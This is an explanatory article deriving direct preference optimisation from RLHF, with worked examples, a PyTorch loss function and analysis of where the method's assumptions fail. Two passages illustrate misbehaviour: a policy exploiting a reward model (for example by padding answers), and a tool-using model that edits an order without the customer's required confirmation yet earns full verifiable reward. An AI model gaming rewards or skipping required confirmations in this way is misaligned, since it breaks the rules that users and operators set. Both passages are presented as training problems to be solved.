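# Direct preference optimisation as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its use in training tool-using models

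## Learning from preferences with a reward model and reinforcement learning

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one response as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it to turn its language model GPT-3 into an assistant that follows instructions. RLHF draws on older ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control, a history Lambert recounts in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). DPO starts from the same mathematical objective as RLHF, so this section explains RLHF first.

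A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $\theta$ for the network's parameters. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

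A policy in reinforcement learning is a distribution over what to do next, and the literature on preference training uses the word for the language model itself.

### Why people compare answers

Developers first train a model to continue text from the internet, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which GPT-3 received a short program and a question about the purpose of one list in it. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options but no answer. Training the model to reproduce good answers written by people helps up to a point, but such answers are slow to write and contain no examples of what to avoid.

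Suppose someone types, "My train was cancelled. Write two sentences to my manager saying I'll miss the nine o'clock meeting." One answer does exactly that. Another runs to three paragraphs, apologises twice and adds that a storm brought down the power lines, which the person never mentioned. Both are fluent, but almost anyone can pick the better one in a few seconds. Nobody knows how to write a formula that would score every such message. Lambert says one of the core reasons preference data works so well is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one.

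People could instead give each answer a mark out of five, but they may use the scale differently. Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, warn that a model fitted to such inconsistent marks can perform poorly. Comparisons don't need a shared scale, but they are still noisy. The labellers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A comparison also shows only which answer the labeller preferred, so the chosen answer may still be wrong.

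The resulting data are preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser").

### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

The first of the three stages of RLHF is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses. With $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ for the set of prompts and human-written responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over it, the loss to minimise is

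$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The loss falls as the model gives the demonstrated responses higher probability. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. One copy of the fine-tuned model is the starting point for further training. Another stays frozen as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the baseline for measuring how far the trained policy drifts in later stages.

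### Stage two: the reward model

Next, the SFT model generates several responses to each prompt in a new set, and labellers compare them. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the labellers' choices. It is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and a complete response $y$, where $\phi$ are the reward model's parameters.

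Nobody ever tells the network what the right number is. The link between numbers and choices comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$\Pr(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

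Here $\succ$ means "is better than, according to the labeller", $\Delta$ is the chosen response's lead in reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Under this model, labellers disagree more often when the rewards are closer.

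Training picks the parameters under which the recorded choices are most probable. Over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of preference pairs, that means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{R}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, the pair adds about 0.31 to the loss. If it scores the chosen response 1 point below, the pair adds about 1.31, and the gradient pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's.

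This loss depends only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a given prompt doesn't change it. The absolute level of the reward is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted it so that the human-written demonstrations had an average reward of zero. The derivation of DPO relies on the loss being unaffected by such shifts.

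To collect more comparisons from each labeller, Ouyang and colleagues asked for rankings of four to nine responses, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch element prevented this. In a separate test, they trained reward models on some groups of labellers and tested them on another. The models predicted the unseen group's choices about 70% of the time, against 72% for the labellers they had trained on. The labellers themselves agreed about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to improve on this measure.

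### Stage three: reinforcement learning against the reward model

The last stage trains the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly, without moving too far from the reference policy. In the objective that Rafailov and colleagues give, training maximises

$$\bar r(\theta)\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The first term is the average of $r_\phi(x,y)$ over responses that the policy itself writes to prompts from the dataset. The second is a penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

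$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy is zero when both give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. It grows quickly when the trained policy favours responses that the reference policy would almost never generate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the training objective penalises this divergence.

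A simple example shows the effect of $\beta$. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference policy gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the first response. With $\beta=1$, the best policy gives it 73% of the time. Going up to 90% would raise the average reward from 0.73 to 0.90, but the penalty would rise by more, from 0.11 to 0.37. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy is so small that the best policy gives the first response more than 99.99% of the time.

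Training penalises drift because the reward model measures what people want only roughly, and only for the sort of response it was trained on. Those responses came mostly from the SFT model. For very different responses the scores are extrapolations, and a policy under strong pressure to raise its score will find responses that the reward model scores too highly. For instance, if labellers tended to favour the longer of two answers, the policy may learn to pad every answer. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit this over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that without it the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

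Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made the OpenAI models worse at some standard language tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. When Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$, the reward fell considerably, and scores on the two reading-comprehension tests they used to study the problem never fully recovered. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the updates worked better.

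Labellers preferred the outputs of the trained model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### What makes the third stage costly

SFT trains on fixed text, so ordinary gradient descent applies. In the third stage, the policy generates the text by choosing discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through those choices from the reward back to the parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore uses trial and error. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts from the score $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The update makes the tokens of better-than-expected responses more likely, and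 the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they determine whether a response is better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Ouyang and colleagues used, trains another network, the value function, to predict the reward still to come from a partial response. It also limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Lambert also covers, needs no value function because it samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

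Reinforcement learning requires extra computing because the model must keep generating new responses throughout training. A model can process a finished response in one parallel pass, but it has to generate a new one token by token. Responses sampled from the model during training are called on-policy data, in contrast to responses from people or other models. (The term is used more loosely for preference data, and Lambert applies it to responses from the current family of models.) For the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 4.9 for SFT. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, far more than either stage, so the amount of computing was probably not what kept most groups from using RLHF.

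Memory is a tighter constraint. Xiao and Zhu count four networks in the standard PPO set-up: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value function. All four use a language model architecture. Two of them are trained at the same time, and training a network takes several times as much memory as running it.

RLHF also requires choosing $\beta$, the learning rate, the limit on each update, the number of samples per update and the scaling of the reward, and a poor choice of any one can spoil the training run. Rafailov and colleagues describe RLHF as complex and often unstable. OpenAI trained its 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, partly because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, recalls that when DPO appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to build open versions of RLHF, and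 that most models called "aligned" had only been through SFT.

### Models that use tools

InstructGPT's training problem is about as simple as reinforcement learning gets, because the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. A tool-using model works in several steps. It can call outside software, such as a search engine or a database, as well as write text for a person, and its next step depends on what the software returns.

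For example, a customer might ask an online shop to change the jacket in order 4417 from medium to large. The model can look up orders, check stock and edit orders. The shop allows only one edit per order, and the customer must confirm it first. The model calls the look-up function, which returns an unshipped order for a medium jacket and a scarf. It then calls the stock function, which shows that four large jackets are left. The model describes the change to the customer and warns that the order can't be edited again. After the customer agrees, the model calls the edit function, receives a confirmation and tells the customer that the order has been changed.

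Each call or message from the model is an action, $a_t$. Whatever comes back, from the software or from the customer, is an observation, $o_t$. The state, $s_t$, is everything the model has to go on at step $t$: the shop's rules, the request, and all the actions and observations so far. The full record, from the request to the closing message, is the trajectory, $\tau$. Its probability is a product over the steps:

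$$p_\theta(\tau)=\prod_{t}\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\;P(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The first factor is the policy. The second depends on the shop's system and the customer, and training the model does not change it. Xiao and Zhu use the same terms, but their action is a single token and their state is all the text before it. The two usages are consistent because the probability of a whole call is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

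Tasks like this often permit a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking the outcome, without any model of human preference. Here the program would compare the order in the shop's database with the correct final order. A model that edited the order without asking would break the shop's rule but earn the same reward, because the database would end in the same correct state. A preference pair can record the difference by comparing either two whole trajectories for the same request or two actions, asking and editing, in the same state.

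DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, so it does not need to sample from the policy during training. It fits the policy to preference pairs with one supervised loss. Like RLHF, it uses preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model, a frozen reference policy and the coefficient $\beta$, and it normally starts from an SFT model.

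## How DPO turns the reward model into a loss on the language model

RLHF first fits a reward model to people's choices and then searches for the policy that does best under it. But for any given reward, the best policy has an exact formula. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted this expression into the loss that RLHF uses to train reward models. The result is a loss on the language model itself.

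### The best policy for a given reward

RLHF's third stage maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy can treat each prompt separately, so it is enough to solve the problem for one prompt $x$. Let $\pi$ be any distribution over responses, whether or not a particular network could represent it. Writing out the KL divergence and taking out a factor of $-\beta$ puts both terms inside one average:

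$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Now write $r/\beta$ as the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, which moves the reward into the denominator:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator is a reweighted reference policy: each response's reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. If these values added up to 1 over all responses, the average would be a KL divergence. In general they don't. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$, called the partition function, gives a distribution $\pi^*$ that does:

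$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The denominator above equals $Z(x)\,\pi^*(y\mid x)$. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every response, it comes out of the average:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. By Gibbs' inequality, the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so the objective reaches its maximum, $\beta\log Z(x)$, only at $\pi^*$.

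This example assumes that the earlier request for a two-sentence message to a manager has only three possible responses. Response A mentions a made-up storm, B is factual but three sentences long, and C does exactly what the person asked. The calculation below uses $\beta=1$.

| Response | $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Reward $r$ | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r}$ | $\pi^*$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
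| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |
| Sum | 1 | | $Z=2.793$ | 1 | |

The best policy gives C a little over half the probability. Its average reward is 1.35 and its penalty is 0.32, so its objective is 1.03, which is $\log 2.793$. The reference policy scores 0.70. A policy that always chooses C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 1.61, so it scores 0.39.

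B's probability falls slightly, from 0.300 to 0.292, even though a labeller would prefer B to A 73% of the time. A response gains probability only if its reward is above $\beta\log Z(x)$, here 1.027, and B's reward is just below that. So a chosen response can lose probability even under the best policy.

Researchers knew this formula long before DPO; Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) call it well known in *From r to Q* and cite work from 2008. A year before DPO, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpreted it as a Bayesian update in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence from the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the result sum to 1. On this view, the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is one way to approximate a target distribution that the reward has already fixed. Training can fail because the target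 is wrong or because the approximation is poor, and Korbak and colleagues argue for treating these problems separately.

The formula for $\pi^*$ is hard to use because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Even estimating the sum takes a lot of computation, but DPO does not need to compute $Z(x)$.

### Solving for the reward

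Take the logarithm of both sides of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearrange:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log Z(x)\right]$$

The first term compares the probabilities that two language models assign to the same response, both of which are easy to compute. The intractable sum appears only in the second term, which depends on the prompt but not on the response.

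The last column of the table leaves out the second term. Its log-ratios are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973, while the rewards were 0, 1 and 2. Each is 1.027 below its reward, but the gaps between neighbouring responses are still exactly 1. Someone who knew only the two policies and $\beta$ could therefore recover every difference in reward for this prompt, but not the rewards themselves.

The overall level of the rewards for a prompt does not matter. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, because the Bradley-Terry model depends only on differences in reward. They also have the same best policy, because adding $f(x)$ to every reward multiplies both $Z(x)$ and each reweighted value by $\exp(f(x)/\beta)$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. In the example,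 raising all three rewards by 10 would make $Z$ about 22,000 times larger and leave the probabilities at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

Since $\beta\log Z(x)$ is itself a function of the prompt alone, dropping it gives an equivalent reward.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that every class of equivalent rewards contains one that equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio of some policy $\pi$ to the reference policy, provided that $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. Writing the reward in this form therefore doesn't exclude any class of rewards. The proof takes any reward in the class, finds its best policy and subtracts $\beta\log Z(x)$ from the reward. The result is $\beta$ times that policy's log-ratio to the reference policy, and it is still in the same class.

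Each class contains only one reward of this log-ratio form. Suppose there were two, with policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$, and the rewards differed by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$ for every response. Both sides must sum to 1 over the responses, so $\exp(f(x)/\beta)=1$ and $f(x)=0$. The reward of log-ratio form is therefore the only one in its class for which $Z(x)=1$. In the example, its values are −1.027, −0.027 and 0.973.

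The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ has no effect on the best policy, but Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as a value function for the reference policy, which gives reinforcement learning a baseline for judging whether a reward is high or low for the prompt $x$. Without a baseline, the updates can vary so much from sample to sample that training becomes unstable. PPO has to learn a baseline, and some earlier work used the reward of a human-written answer instead, but the log-ratio form of the reward does not need a baseline.

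### From reward differences to the DPO loss

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)\big)$, where $r^*$ is the hidden reward behind people's choices. Let $\pi^*$ now be the best policy for that reward, and write both rewards in terms of it. Both contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cancels in the subtraction:

$$\Pr(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

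$Z$ cancels only because both responses answer the same prompt. With two different prompts, $Z$ would take two different values and the difference would remain.

Nobody knows $\pi^*$, but the equation gives the probability of every recorded choice in terms of it. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. The log-ratio for the trainable policy is the implicit reward:

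$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

where both probabilities are those of the response $y$ to the prompt $x$. The chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's is the margin, $m_\theta$. The DPO loss is the average negative log-probability of the choices in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log\sigma(m_\theta)\big],\qquad m_\theta=\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

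Everything in it is an ordinary differentiable function of $\theta$, so plain gradient descent works, as it does for SFT.

The same steps work for rankings, such as those Ouyang and colleagues collected. The Plackett-Luce model extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the response's reward. For responses numbered from best to worst,

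$$\Pr(y_1\succ\dots\succ y_K\mid x)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\exp\big(r^*(x,y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp\big(r^*(x,y_j)\big)}$$

Substituting the log-ratio form puts a factor of $Z(x)^\beta$ in the top and bottom of every fraction, so it cancels again. According to Lambert, people use this version far less than the pairwise version.

### What one update does

Two facts are enough to find the gradient. The derivative of $\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(-m)$, and the reference policy is frozen, so its terms vanish when the margin is differentiated:

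$$\nabla_\theta m_\theta=\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sigma(-m_\theta)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Gradient descent moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the round brackets pushes the chosen response's log-probability up, and the second pushes the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-m_\theta)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit reward ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. (Readers who check this against the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues will find the chosen and rejected responses swapped there, which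 reverses the weight. The main text has it right.)

Suppose $\beta=0.1$, and the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. Training starts from a copy of the reference policy, so both log-ratios are zero at first. After some updates, the policy's log-probabilities are −38 for the chosen response and −41 for the rejected one. The log-ratios are now 2 and −3, and multiplying them by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3. The table also shows a policy that has moved equally far in the wrong direction.

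| | $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ | $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| After good updates | −38 | −41 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| After bad updates | −42 | −35 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |

The margin is small compared with the change in the probabilities. The reference policy made the rejected response about 7 times as probable as the chosen one. After the good updates, the chosen response is about 20 times as probable as the rejected one. Because $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.378, so the loss still gives this pair a large weight.

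The margin measures change from the reference policy, so it can be positive even when the chosen response is still less probable than the rejected one. If the chosen response had a log-probability of −39.5 and the rejected one −38.5, the margin would be 0.1, but the rejected response would still be 2.7 times as probable. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to argue that the two methods are equivalent only under certain conditions.

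A smaller $\beta$ lets the same preferences move the policy much further from the reference policy, as it does in RLHF. Suppose many labellers compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_w$. The loss on these comparisons alone is lowest when $\sigma(m_\theta)=p$, where the policy predicts the labellers' split exactly. If 73% prefer $y_w$, the margin is then 1. This makes the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one 2.7 times what they were under the reference policy if $\beta=1$, and about 22,000 times if $\beta=0.1$. If all the labellers agree, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows.

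The weight also helps keep the model's text coherent. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, a simpler method that raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones with fixed weights. Asked to summarise Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote nonsense, including one summary that was almost entirely the word "when". They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. A log-probability has no lower limit, and a fixed weight never stops pushing it down, whereas DPO's weight shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The reference policy appears in the gradient only through DPO's weight, so with a fixed weight, nothing would hold the policy near its starting point.

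### The loss in code

The loss needs only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the two policies. Given those, it takes a few lines of PyTorch:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(pol_w, pol_l, ref_w, ref_l, beta=0.1):
    # inputs: tensors of summed log-probabilities, one entry per pair
    reward_w = beta * (pol_w - ref_w)    # implicit reward, chosen
    reward_l = beta * (pol_l - ref_l)    # implicit reward, rejected
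    margin = reward_w - reward_l
    return -F.logsigmoid(margin).mean()
```

With inputs of −38, −41, −40 and −38, the function returns 0.474, as in the second row of the table.

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, the implicit reward of a response is also a sum over its tokens. *From r to Q* shows that the derivation still works if the true reward arrives in parts, one for each token. The best policy's expected total reward from the prompt onwards, net of the drift penalty, then replaces $\beta\log Z(x)$ and cancels in the same way when both responses start from the same prompt. Each token's term in the sum combines the reward for that token with the change in expected future reward that the token causes.

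### Where the reward model went

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, introduce DPO as one of the methods that "bypass reward modeling". DPO does remove the separate reward network, but it still fits a reward model. Lambert says people often misunderstand this point. RLHF's reward model loss and the DPO loss have the same form:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

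RLHF and DPO both fit a Bradley-Terry model to the same preference pairs by maximum likelihood. The difference is that the reward in RLHF is a number from an extra output layer, while in DPO it is $\beta$ times a log-ratio of two language models' probabilities.

The second form makes RLHF's third stage unnecessary. Put the implicit reward into the formula for the best policy, and the reweighted reference probability of each response becomes

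$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

These values already sum to 1, so the best policy for the implicit reward is $\pi_\theta$ itself. This is true at every step of training, including the first, when the implicit reward is zero everywhere and the best policy is the reference policy. Each update changes the reward model and its best policy together, so DPO doesn't need reinforcement learning to find that policy.

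In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) describe DPO as classification over reward models built from a policy's log-probabilities. They prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same policy under idealised conditions, the main one being that the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards. The proof uses the fact that describing the same set of models with different parameters does not change which one maximum likelihood selects as the best fit to the data.

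The implicit reward is also easy to inspect. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the DPO implementation in the TRL training library records the average implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses during training, along with the average margin between them and the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. After training, anyone with both the policy and the reference policy can compute the implicit reward of a new response. These scores can rank responses to the same prompt, but they can't be compared across prompts, because the missing $\beta\log Z(x)$ differs between prompts. An explicit reward model trained only on comparisons within prompts has the same limitation.

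## What the derivation assumes and what happens when an assumption fails

DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy if four assumptions hold. In the order in which the derivation relies on them, they are:

1. People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.
2. The preference pairs cover the responses that the policy may come to produce.
3. The network can represent the best policy.
4. There are enough pairs to find that policy.

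No real training run meets all four exactly. Some failures hurt both methods equally and others hurt DPO more, but a weak reward model hurts only RLHF. (Tasks with several turns add a further condition, because the normalising terms may no longer cancel.)

### Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, preferences depend only on differences in reward, but real preferences can form a cycle. Suppose 75% of labellers prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer C to A. No set of rewards fits these preferences. With equal numbers of each comparison, the closest fit gives all three responses the same reward, so DPO leaves their relative probabilities as they were under the reference policy.

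When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF does no better than DPO, because it fits its reward model under the same assumption. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that the two methods still have the same optimal policy, as long as some finite set of rewards minimises the Bradley-Terry loss.

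That condition fails when everyone prefers the same response. Recall that the DPO loss on a pair is lowest when $\sigma(m_\theta)=p$, the share of labellers who prefer $y_w$. The margin is then

$$m^*=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The margin $m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is 2.2 when 90% agree and 4.6 when 99% agree, and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by $\exp(m^*/\beta)$. For any fixed $p$ below 1, a larger $\beta$ makes this factor smaller. At $p=1$ the factor is infinite for every $\beta$, so the best policy never produces the rejected response. The KL penalty therefore restrains the policy less as preferences become more certain.

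Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all choose it about half the time, and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. The same problem affects any response that appears in the data only as a loser, since DPO pushes its probability towards zero at any $\beta$. If every response in a dataset appears only once, this happens to half of them.

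Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF handles unanimous preferences better than DPO because reward models underfit in practice. Developers regularise reward models, so even when all annotators prefer the same response, the difference in reward is finite and the KL penalty can still limit how far the policy moves. For example, with a reward difference of 3 and $\beta=1$, a policy that starts with even odds between the two responses ends up giving the preferred one 95% of the time. DPO trained to convergence would give it 100% of the time. Stopping DPO early provides some of the same protection.

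#### The IPO loss

Azar and colleagues also propose a different loss. They start from a general objective, in which $\mu$ is the distribution that the compared responses came from and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\Big[\Psi\big(\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both correspond to $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $q$ is the probability that a response wins a comparison. This function rises steeply as $q$ approaches 1. Raising $q$ from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to $\Psi$, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, although few people would notice the second improvement.

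Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(q)=q$ instead. The reward of a response is then its average probability of beating another response, which can't exceed 1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes IPO as RLHF with this reward in place of the learned one. Like DPO, it reduces to a supervised loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\frac{m_\theta}{\beta}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

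Here $m_\theta/\beta$ is the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. The IPO loss for a pair is zero when its margin is exactly 0.5. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, the good updates brought the margin to 0.5. IPO would stop there, while DPO would still give the pair a weight of 0.378 and push the margin higher.

If labellers disagree, the IPO loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of $p-\tfrac12$. The table compares the two methods for a prompt with two responses, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one half, and $\beta=1$.

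| Labellers who prefer $y_w$ | DPO margin | DPO probability of $y_w$ | IPO margin | IPO probability of $y_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

In a simulation with three responses and one recorded comparison for each pair, Azar and colleagues trained policies with DPO and IPO for 18,000 steps. The DPO policy learned to always choose the response that had won both its comparisons, at every $\beta$ they tried. The IPO policy stayed closer to the uniform reference policy as $\beta$ grew. They tested IPO only on toy problems like this one and left language models to later work.

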